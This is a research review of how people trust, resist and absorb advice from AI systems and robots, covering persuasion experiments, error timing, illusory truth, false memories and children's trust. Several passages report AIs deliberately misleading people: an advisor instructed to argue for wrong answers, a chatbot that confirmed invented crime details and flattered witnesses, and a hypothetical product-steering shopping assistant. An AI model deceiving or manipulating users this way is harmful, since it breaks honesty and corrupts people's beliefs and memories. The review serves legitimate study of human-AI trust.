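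Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements with AI advisors from the first and last rounds of their experiments and found that confidence explains much of this. They estimate from their model that correct advice is only about one percentage point more likely than wrong advice to persuade someone who is 50% confident, but 17 points more likely to persuade someone who is 90% confident. Confidence matters much more among people who are right to begin with. As their confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of talking them out of their answer falls from 82% to 60%. Among people who are wrong, it falls only from 83% to 77%.

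So knowing the answer helps people resist a wrong one, but on these questions people often thought they knew the answer when they didn't. They gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

True answers had an advantage partly because the AI sometimes abandoned the side it was told to argue. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. The AI was told to argue for day 5 but gave in during 54% of conversations. When the researchers excluded every conversation in which the AI gave in, the overall advantage for true answers fell just short of statistical significance. But this may be too strict, because some participants may have made the AI give in by arguing well.

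The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth used GPT-5, which never gave in during 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the questions that had caused the most trouble. In the fifth round, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was far wider for human advisors, who persuaded 65% when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. If later models are also better at defending a false answer consistently, people will have fewer contradictions to notice.

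When hints came without an argument, people did not follow true ones more often than false ones. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, people who got no feedback followed 25% of the true hints that contradicted their answer and 32% of the false ones. They apparently needed to hear the argument to find its flaws.

### Mistaken or misleading?

After Experiment 1, students rated two possible reasons for the advisor's errors on a seven-point scale: that it had made mistakes, and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The second reason was true. Average ratings for the always-wrong advisor were 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions, while both averaged 4.9 for the advisor that was right half the time. Jones and colleagues infer that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

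The equal ratings may have been fair, however, because the students had little evidence to judge by. The questions had tempting wrong answers that many people chose, so an honest advisor could have chosen them too. Four errors in a row hint that the advisor was wrong on purpose, but they don't prove it. The consent form had also mentioned that the study involved some deception, which gave students a reason to suspect the advisor whatever it did.

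The distinction still matters for what people do next. If a chatbot is bad at probability, its user can stop asking it about probability. But a shopping assistant that steers customers toward certain products may be accurate about everything except its recommendations, and a record of right answers would make customers more likely to follow them.

### Why earlier studies found learning without feedback

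Jones's team expected people to learn without feedback because others had found that they could. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people quickly form an opinion of an advisor, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Participants guessed the dates of historical events, then saw an advisor's guess and a range of possible years.

People can get some idea of how good such advice is from the answer itself. An advisor who says the US Constitution was signed between 1100 and 2020 clearly has no idea, and a guess of 1450 is absurd. A guess of 1778 is close enough to fit with what many people half remember. A choice between two answers gives people much less to judge by, and a chatbot can also explain away an answer that looks implausible.

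Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) also found learning with two-choice questions in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. They then heard advice from one of four recorded voices, each paired with a photograph of a woman. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest received no feedback on individual answers.

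Both groups moved their answers further toward advisors who were accurate and advisors whose confidence was a guide to their accuracy. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups. People without feedback showed this pattern clearly in how they used the advice, but less strongly in how they rated the advisors.

They could have learned this from agreement. If a person is right with probability *a*, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated, then on a two-choice question they agree with probability

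ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

An advisor and a participant agree when both are right or both are wrong. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right roughly 71% of the time. An advisor who is right 80% of the time then agrees with the participant 63% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees 54% of the time. The gap is small, but participants met each advisor 100 times and could compare it with three others. Participants could also use their own confidence, because an advisor who contradicts them when they are certain is probably wrong.

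The same formula shows why this could not work for Jones's students. In the first four rounds, they had been right on exactly half of the questions, so *a* was 0.5. The formula then gives 0.5 whatever the value of *b*, so the students could learn nothing about the advisor from whether it agreed with them. Their confidence couldn't help either, because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that the students were very sure of. Jones and colleagues point out that their design may have prevented the students from learning this way.

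Their finding is therefore only that people failed to detect a bad advisor when their own judgment was no better than chance. Someone who asks a chatbot about a field they know well, and whose confident answers are mostly right, may notice on their own that it is unreliable. But Pescetelli and Yeung warn that people who judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them will overrate one that shares their mistakes. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the tempting wrong answers that people tend to give anyway, so people who judged it this way would have overrated it.

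### From five puzzles to ordinary use

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one American university. Experiment 4 included older adults, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without it comes entirely from students. No one earned money for being right. Five short conversations in one sitting are also a poor test of what happens over months of using the same chatbot, when people might notice a pattern or form a habit of not checking.

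Most chatbot errors are unintentional, whereas this advisor was instructed to persuade people. But those instructions cannot fully explain the failure to learn, because people without feedback also did not learn when they got only hints with no arguments. In that group, hints from the always-right advisor persuaded 19% of people, and hints from the always-wrong advisor persuaded 16%.

The all-or-nothing feedback is a more serious limit. Outside a laboratory, people are seldom told whether each answer is right. They notice some errors at once, such as directions to a missing menu item, but a badly configured firewall may look fine for years. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a study in which people set up computer security with help from a chatbot that gave some of them deliberately bad advice. When they could not follow its directions through the computer's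 menus, they distrusted it. One participant lost all trust after opening the wrong program, although the directions were correct. Bad security advice that they could carry out damaged trust less. People excused it or ignored the chatbot's earlier performance, and the order of the tasks had no apparent effect on their trust.

Professional knowledge can partly replace feedback. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations substantially less than right ones before learning which were wrong. Over 21 cases, their trust fell in one series and stayed fairly steady in the other, so repeated errors did not always reduce it.

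### Early errors and late errors

Jones's results for the always-wrong advisor don't show whether a single mistake damages trust more at the start or at the end. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images, each with a classifier's verdict on whether it was dangerous or harmful. For most participants, one verdict was a false alarm, either minor or severe, that came first, last or somewhere in between. Participants acted as a military operator or a social media moderator and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

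Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was much lower after a severe final error (2.72) than after a minor one (3.35). The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military scenario, and the most relevant comparison, between a severe error at the start and a severe error at the end, is not listed among them. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

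Other research finds that early errors do more damage than later ones. In two experiments on predictive algorithms, *When Algorithms Err* found that the effect of a substantial error on reliance depends on how long people have used the algorithm. *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, Indiana University's summary of research led by Antino Kim, says that early mistakes are more harmful and that users generally forgive later ones. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), experienced users who saw a system's errors first kept a low opinion of it even as it became more accurate.

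Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 recent studies and found only two about errors and their timing. One reported that late errors damaged trust more, and the other that early errors did, but both found that trust could recover if the system then performed well.

The timing of the measurement may explain part of the conflict. Freel's participants rated the classifier immediately after the last image, so those who saw a late error had no chance to see it do better, while those who saw an early one had seen 13 correct verdicts since. In daily life, people can also stop using an assistant after a bad first answer, and then they never see the good answers that might have changed their mind.

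### How quickly trust falls and returns

A single error often changes trust more than a single success. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists' trust in a system that identifies pills rose by an average of 3.0 points after a correct prediction and fell by 15.8 after a wrong one. If those averages stayed constant, the system would need more than five correct predictions for each error, or about 84% accuracy, to keep trust level. The changes became smaller as the pharmacists gained experience, so the accuracy needed would shift over time.

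Successes sometimes change people's trust in an AI more than errors do. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a learning model to people's responses to AI systems that stated how confident they were. When the AI was overconfident, people's basic trust in it changed more after errors than after successes, with learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. When the AI was underconfident, trust changed more after successes, with a learning rate of 0.51, compared with 0.14 after errors. People seem to learn most from whichever outcome shows that the stated confidence is misleading.

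An apparent drop in trust after an AI mistake can come mostly from differences between people and tasks. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) assumed that people would have seen AI advice as an obvious mistake if it contradicted a firm belief and barely moved it, so people who rarely take advice had more of these cases. People changed their estimate on 10.7% of the tasks that followed such a mistake, compared with 22.0% of other tasks. After the analysis allowed for differences between people and tasks, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer significant.

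Losing trust can also be a mistake. The 2021 study of outcome feedback found that when an AI did worse than they did on one task, people trusted it less on the next and made larger errors, even though the AI was better on average.

Most evidence on whether trust recovers comes from people's own reports, and much of it concerns robots. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust in a bathing-assistance robot dipped after its first errors, then returned almost to its starting level even though the errors continued. But in an experiment with 240 people reported by the World Economic Forum (2023), no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully repaired trust in a robot after it had made three mistakes. Researchers at the University at Buffalo (2025) gave more than 300 working adults written workplace scenarios and found that describing an AI as highly competent did not restore trust after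 a major error.

An AI assistant may keep people's trust by admitting its mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that self-correction was the only strategy that corrected a social chatbot's error without damaging its credibility, because people took the admission as a sign of honesty. This helps users only if the chatbot catches its errors. If it corrects a few and misses the rest, people could trust it more than they should.

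## Does a false answer from an AI last after the AI has gone?

Someone who stops trusting an AI assistant may still retain its errors. She may remember a false claim without believing it, or she may believe it, perhaps having forgotten where she heard it. She may also have learned a wrong rule and keep applying it to questions the assistant never answered. Most experiments on these effects with AI systems end within a single session, so there is little evidence on how long the effects last.

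### Why a repeated claim seems truer

People tend to judge a statement as more true if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes their study, in which college students rated the truth of 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. Students gave repeated statements higher ratings than statements they saw only once, whether the statements were true or false.

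In the usual design, people first read or hear a set of statements, mostly obscure enough that few will know whether they are true. Later they rate the truth of those statements mixed in with new ones, and researchers compare the average ratings of the repeated and new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated a small but consistent difference of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature.

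The most common explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and mistake the ease for truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so the ideas seem to fit together. Neither explanation requires people to remember where they heard the claim.

*The Trajectory of Truth* points out that ease and familiarity should fade with time, so the effect of repetition should weaken. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect averaged 0.46 when people gave their ratings immediately and 0.25 when they gave them more than a week later. But the studies also differed in other ways, and Ye and colleagues found no steady decline after accounting for those differences.

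Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People rated a statement as truer the more often they had seen it, but the biggest increase came the second time they saw it. If the same holds for chatbots, an assistant that restates a wrong answer once may already cause much of the increase in belief that repetition can produce.

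The effect also depends on what people are doing when they first see the claim. It averaged 0.10 in studies that asked people to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it, and 0.42 in studies that gave them an unrelated task. Knowing the source may help less. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, labeling statements as advertising or as scientific studies did not significantly change how true people later found them.

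### Ruby the Robot

The best-known developmental study used a cartoon robot as the speaker. In *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*, Fazio and Sherry (2020) tested 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. Participants wore headphones and heard "Ruby the Robot" make 24 statements about nature, half of them false. They said whether each statement was interesting. After about a minute of mazes or puzzles, they heard Ruby make the same 24 statements and 24 new ones, and judged whether each was true.

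All three age groups called the repeated statements true more often than the new ones, even though everyone had been told beforehand that Ruby would be wrong about some things. The statements ranged from ones that even five-year-olds would probably know to be true or false to ones that would puzzle adults, and repetition had an effect at every level of difficulty. According to *How Repetition Affects What Kids and Adults Believe* (2021), the researchers' own account for young readers, repetition even made adults more likely to accept that wasps make honey.

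Five-year-olds are not good at reflecting on their own thinking, so treating repetition as a sign of truth probably doesn't depend on that skill. In Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020), Fazio suggests that children learn to link repetition with truth early because things they hear many times usually are true. The experiment had 24 children in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference between ages. But *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, a larger study using news headlines, also found no significant difference in the size of the effect between children aged 11 to 14 and adults.

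Fazio and Sherry measured belief by asking participants to judge each statement true or not true, but they did this only a minute or so after participants first heard it. The experiment doesn't show whether repetition by a robot works differently from repetition by a person, because the robot, Ruby, made all the statements.

### An assistant that repeats itself

Chatbots often repeat a claim in a summary or restate it when a user objects. Few experiments test how this affects people. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* tested repetition on language models in place of social media users, so its results are not evidence about human beliefs. Liu's survival task, in which the assistant defended its false ranking against objections, is closer to a test of repetition on people. But the assistant also gave reasons, so people may have given in to its arguments rather than to the repetition.

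Researchers could test whether repetition alone makes a false answer last by having an assistant give the same wrong answer once to some people and several times to others, with no new reasons, and asking both groups about it days later. A chatbot that repeats itself adds no evidence, unlike several independent sources making the same claim, which is then more likely to be true.

### False memories after a chatbot interview

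In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of repetition combined with praise and invented detail. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which assumed something false. One of these mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

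The first group answered on a survey form, and the second answered a chatbot that only asked the scripted questions. The third answered a chatbot built on GPT-4 that also commented on each reply. It had instructions to confirm the false details when people accepted them. When someone answered yes to the question about the car, it confirmed the answer, added that a camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A fourth group answered no questions at this stage.

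Everyone then took a memory test, and almost all took it again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported remembering.

| | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who used the chatbot that commented still had their false memories a week later, but the other groups partly caught up. The gap with the group that answered no questions shrank from 26 percentage points to 16, and the gap with the survey group shrank from 15 to 8. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that chance could explain the remaining 8-point gap.

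Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the survey and no-question groups came to confuse the video with later suggestions or with their own imagination. The first memory test may have contributed, because it also asked about the false details. For example, it asked whether people had seen a robber with a tattoo, when none of the robbers had one. So even people who never had a misleading interviewer had come across the tattoo once before the second test.

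Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the comments account for the difference of about 10 points between them in the first test. The experiment can't show which part of the comments was responsible. One conversation, though only a single case, shows an AI restating a false claim after a challenge. A witness doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that the tattoo might have been hard to notice and few people had seen it. The witness later reported having seen the tattoo.

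A false memory here means an answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale. Witnesses were asked what they had seen, so a yes counts as a claim to remember. But the test doesn't fully separate memory from belief. Some witnesses may have pictured the tattoo, while others may have said yes because they believed the chatbot's "records".

Chan and colleagues also report that the chatbot that commented raised people's average confidence in their false memories to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.48 when people were asked no questions. Every false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.48 average must include zeros for people who had none. Part of the difference in confidence therefore reflects how many people had false memories. The setting was close to a worst case, since the chatbot posed as a police interviewer and had instructions to reinforce errors.

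### Going on making the AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people pick up a wrong rule. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive; for the other half, the rule was reversed. A simulated AI displayed its diagnosis above each picture. In the first two experiments, it diagnosed 50 of the 60 samples correctly but got the other ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

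In the first experiment, 169 students misjudged an average of 2.2 of those ten samples with the AI and 0.7 without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also included a phase in which people worked unaided after using the AI.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, replicated the carry-over with 243 new people and moved the AI's mistakes to samples with 60% dark cells. The table gives error rates on whichever samples the AI got wrong. The last row excludes people who read a warning that AI can err before using it. Their error rate after the AI was turned off was lower, at 15%.

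| Experiment | People who had not used the AI | With the AI | Same people after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 5% | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, third | 7% | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | 6% | 35% | 24% |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so every error on these samples matches the AI's answer. The middle column therefore shows how often people followed the AI across all faulty trials, with its advice always on display. This rate is a little below the 42% in Shaw and Nave's first study, where people chose whether to ask the AI. But the puzzles in that study were hard, and people would often have made the same mistake alone. Here people working alone were almost always right, so the AI caused most of the errors.

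Between just under half and almost nine tenths of these additional errors remained once the AI was off. In the third experiment of 2023, practicing alone first did not protect people. Those who began unaided got 7% of these samples wrong, then 37% once they had the AI.

Vicente and Matute also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, to see whether the AI's influence would spread to new cases. The rule could not classify these samples, and the AI had never labeled them. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI gave an average of 2.9 of these five samples the diagnosis that the AI had wrongly favored, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7. This is the best evidence that people had learned something from the AI and were not only slow to start looking carefully again, because inattention alone should not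 push answers in one direction.

It is less clear what they had learned. They may have moved the boundary, so that 40% dark cells now seemed enough for a positive diagnosis. Or they may have learned only that one diagnosis was common, because the AI gave it to 40 of the 60 samples when the correct number was 30. Unlike a remembered answer to one question, either lesson would lead them to repeat the AI's error on cases the AI had never assessed.

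Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second 2023 experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI noticed errors, and in the third, 81% of participants did. In the last 2026 experiment, those who had read no warning but noticed errors put the error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%. But the people who noticed errors were not necessarily the ones who copied them. In two of the three 2023 experiments, people who made more of the same errors as the AI also thought it was more accurate.

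Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but participants judged the samples without AI help later in the same sitting. The participants were students and online volunteers, not doctors. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed, apparently unintentionally, after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

### Biases that grow with use

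People can also pick up an AI's bias on a task where they cannot easily see that the AI is wrong. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. The researchers had trained an AI on the answers of 50 earlier participants, who called 53% of the sets sad. The AI exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% sad.

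Fifty new people first worked alone and called 49.9% of the sets sad. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the AI's and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot looked at people's first answers, which they could not have copied because they had not yet seen the AI's. In these answers, people called 56.3% of the sets sad on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. By then they had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting rate to the AI's.

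Another group saw answers from human partners and showed no significant change. This comparison alone doesn't prove that AI is more influential, because the human partners had less bias to pass on. But when Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as another person's, the rate in the last block reached only 55.3%. People learned more from the same answers when they believed that an AI had given them.

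In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points shifted their own estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. In a follow-up, 50 people who interacted only with the biased algorithm shifted their estimates by about 5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same.

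The AI gave answers throughout both tasks, so the results show that people learned from it, but not whether that learning lasted once it was gone. A third experiment, with 100 people, tested this using pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. People chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, both before and after seeing either these pictures or abstract patterns. Those who saw the pictures chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. Among those who saw the patterns, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

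Participants in that experiment picked up an impression of what financial managers look like and used it to judge new faces, much as Vicente and Matute's participants did with new tissue samples. They did not receive a false answer to remember or believe. They made their second round of choices after seeing the pictures in the same experiment, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such a bias would last.

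## When do young children start to discount a robot that has been wrong?

From about age three, children trust a robot less if it has misnamed familiar objects. They are more lenient with a person who makes the same mistakes, but by about five they discount the person as well. Most of the evidence comes from selective trust tasks in which a robot or voice assistant names familiar objects correctly or incorrectly and then names an unfamiliar one.

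Some experiments give each child one informant, while others use two that disagree. A child with one informant can reject the new name it offers, so these experiments show whether children accept answers from a source that has been wrong. When there are two informants, the child has to choose between them, and choosing the accurate robot's answer may mean that she rejects the other robot or only that she thinks it a little less reliable.

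### One informant at a time

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child watched either a robot or a woman name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then name new ones. The robot was Nao, a humanoid about two feet tall that is used in much of this research. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, so that the child would not feel pressed to agree with the informant.

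Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. Li and Yow divided the children at the median age, roughly four years and seven months. The younger half trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate woman, while the older half distrusted both about equally.

The age bands were split at the middle of this sample, so the dividing line doesn't mark an age at which children's thinking changes. With two age bands and four kinds of informant, each group also had only about 15 children.

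A newer experiment supports the finding about younger children. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, averaging four years and one month old, to a voice assistant, a robot or a human that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted the human even after mistakes. The result for the voice assistant suggests that children can discount a machine that has no face or limbs.

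Before the task, Geng and colleagues asked the children how far they thought their informant could act for itself. These questions may have made some children more wary of the machines. However, the younger children in Li and Yow's study were just as lenient toward people, so the questions are unlikely to be the full explanation.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow relate this leniency to young children's tendency to believe what people tell them, even when the speaker has been wrong before. They suggest that preschoolers may not readily extend this bias to robots.

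### A partner who guesses wrong

Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, tested how children respond when a partner's accuracy changes. They had 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven or nine play a game with either the robot Nao or an adult. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The researchers set the partner's guesses in advance so that the child would gain trust, lose it and then regain it. They counted trust as gained or regained once the child copied the partner's guess three times in a row, and as lost once the child chose the other box three times in a row.

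Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no substantial difference overall. Three-year-olds tended to trust the human more than the robot, but only 22 of them were tested across both partners.

Meeting the test for trust is weak evidence that any one child trusted the partner. Each phase lasted up to ten rounds, and a child who pointed at random would copy the partner three times in a row at some point in about 51% of such phases. The partner also couldn't see where the doll was, so a child who stopped copying it may have decided that its luck had run out rather than that it didn't know what things are called.

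### Two robots that disagree

In *What? That's Not a Chair!* (2019), Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues showed two identical-looking Nao robots, Casey and Taylor, to children aged three to five at a Canadian daycare center. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other got all four wrong. The robots then disagreed about which of two unfamiliar objects was a "ferber", and the experimenter asked the child to hand over the ferber.

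Children chose the accurate robot's object 70.6% of the time, significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This does not mean that they accepted the inaccurate robot's word on the other 29.4% of trials, because they had to hand over something. Suppose that children used the robots' records on a share *k* of the trials and guessed on the rest. The expected score would then be

k + (1 − k) / 2

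A score of 0.706 gives a *k* of about 0.41, so children could have reached this score by using the record on only about two trials in five.

The effect did not appear in a harder version of the task. Each robot called a different object a "gilly", and the experimenter then asked for the "cheena". A child who believes the accurate robot about the gilly should conclude that the other object is the cheena, but children showed no reliable preference. They may have struggled with the extra step, or forgotten which of two identical robots had made the mistakes.

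Geiskkovitch and colleagues also tested whether children would follow instructions from a robot that had misnamed objects. When it was time to clean up, one robot told them to put the basket of toys on a red sheet of paper and the other told them to put it on a white one. The first time, the children split almost evenly. The second time, 13 of the 17 obeyed the robot that had misnamed the objects, although this result was not statistically significant. The task measured obedience rather than belief, because neither sheet was the right place for the basket.

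With only 17 children, this experiment could easily have missed real effects. The analysis excluded four others: two were too shy to interact with the robots, one was afraid and one gave the experimenter both objects every time.

Children may also copy what a robot does without judging whether it makes sense. *Honest machines?*, a 2024 review, describes preschoolers imitating the robot Nao even when its actions obviously served no purpose, much as children imitate people. A child who rejects what a robot says may therefore still copy its actions or follow its instructions.

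### A competent robot against an incompetent person

A Canadian group directly tested whether children care more about a teacher being accurate than being human, by pitting a robot that was right against a person who was wrong. When learning new words, three-year-olds trusted the two equally, while five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot. The results were similar with the humanlike robot Nao and with Cozmo, which doesn't look human, so they did not depend on a humanlike shape.

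Three members of that group have since extended the work to informants that don't speak. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (2026), Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann report that three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot, even though it showed little sign of agency.

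A three-year-old who shows no clear preference between an accurate robot and an inaccurate person may still have noticed which one was right. In a forced choice, the youngest children seem to weigh the person's mistakes about as heavily as the fact that the other informant is a machine. This fits the single-informant results, in which younger children held mistakes against a robot more than against a person.

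### When the robot and the person are both right

Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), added a condition in which both informants, a human and a robot, named familiar objects correctly. In each of the other two conditions, only one of them did. The 111 children, aged three to six, took part online, with parents guiding them through videos of the informants. Children then saw a new object, said which informant they wanted to ask about it, heard both name it and said which name was right.

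Children preferred the accurate informant when the other had been wrong, but leaned toward the robot when both had been right. Dolan (2024) writes in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older children increasingly preferred the human, especially if the human had been reliable.

This finding and Li and Yow's, that it was the younger children who favored the human, seem to contradict each other but concern different situations. Li and Yow's children favored the human only after mistakes, when they could accept or reject a single informant. In Stower and colleagues' condition where both informants had been right, children had no reason based on accuracy to choose either, so a mild liking for the robot could have determined their choice. Stower and colleagues had no condition in which both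 informants were wrong, which might have shown whether children still prefer the robot when neither informant deserves trust.

The children also tended to choose the robot when asked whom they would like to have as a friend or tell a secret to. Stower and colleagues conclude that a robot's mistake does not necessarily put children off interacting with it. A child may therefore keep playing with a robot and asking it questions after she has stopped believing its answers.

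### Voice assistants and reputations

Children can also lean toward a machine that has no body. *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a Xiaomi smart speaker with a woman, using recorded videos that seemed to respond to the child. In the first experiment, 90 Chinese children aged four to six and 30 adults heard the two give conflicting answers, with no earlier record of accuracy for either. The questions were about the names of invented objects and the customs of an invented people, such as what to wear to a festival.

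Six-year-olds sided with the voice assistant more often than four- and five-year-olds, and adults did so more often than six-year-olds. Dolan reports the opposite age trend for robots. As children get older, they may come to expect a voice assistant to know facts and find a small humanoid robot less appealing. The experiments were also run in different countries and offered different choices, which might explain the opposite trends.

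In the second experiment, with 90 children aged three to five and a new group of 30 adults, one informant named three familiar items correctly and the other named them wrongly, such as calling pants shoes. Every age group then preferred the accurate informant, whether it was the woman or the speaker. Three-year-olds showed a weaker preference than older participants when asked who was right. But when asked to name the new object, they followed the accurate informant about as often as older participants did.

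The experimenter told the children in advance who would give correct answers and who would give wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that three-year-olds can use a warning backed by examples, which is easier than noticing the mistakes unprompted. A parent could give the same warning about a speaker at home.

### Does the robot need a mind?

A robot's apparent mind may matter most to the youngest children. In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, Brink and Wellman (2018) taught new words to 102 three-year-olds using either a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines. Children preferred the accurate robot to the inaccurate one, and did so more strongly when they thought the devices had psychological agency, roughly the ability to think and decide for themselves. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concludes in its account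 of Brink and Wellman's later paper that evidence of accuracy alone is not enough at this age.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that children only track accuracy, since they should then learn from any device that names things correctly. But the evidence for a link with agency depends partly on what each child happened to believe. Children who readily see minds in machines may also pay more attention to them, and so remember better which one was right.

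Geng and colleagues found that beliefs about agency helped explain how much children trusted voice assistants and humans, but they report no such link for robots in their summary of the results. The five-year-olds in the 2026 experiments accepted accurate robots that showed very little agency. So even if three-year-olds trust a robot only when it seems to have a mind, this seems to matter much less at five.

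In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) directly varied how the robot's mind was described, though with older children. In three studies, 287 children aged six to nine saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in color and description. The "mind" robot was said to remember things and make choices, the "heart" robot to feel love and sadness, and the "body" robot to feel hunger and pain. A control robot was said to do none of these things.

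In the first study, 95 children rated from 0 to 3 how much they would like to learn from each robot. The averages were 2.25 for the mind robot, 2.07 for the heart robot, 1.86 for the body robot and 1.27 for the control. The control's low score is unsurprising, since the researchers had said that it could not understand anything. Comparing the mind and body robots is more informative, and only children aged eight and over clearly preferred to learn from the mind robot. In a later study, children trusted the mind robot over the heart robot on factual matters but not on social ones.

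These descriptions covered what a robot could do but not how often it had been right, so the results don't show whether children would keep trusting a robot with a "mind" after it made a mistake. They do suggest that children learn to judge a machine by its kind of mind several years after they begin to judge it by its answers.

### Accuracy, loyalty to people and novelty

Younger children notice a robot's errors and act on them, but they overlook the same errors in a person. Keeping track of who is right explains only part of this behavior, because it would lead children to treat a wrong robot and a wrong person alike. That explanation fits the older children in Li and Yow's study well, and it also fits the five-year-olds who chose a competent robot over an incompetent human.

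A default preference for people would explain that leniency, as well as the three-year-olds' hesitation to side with an accurate robot. But children with that preference should also trust an accurate person more than an accurate robot, and Li and Yow found no such difference. The preference may matter only when an informant has been wrong, but that still can't explain why the younger children in Stower's study leaned toward the robot when both informants had been right.

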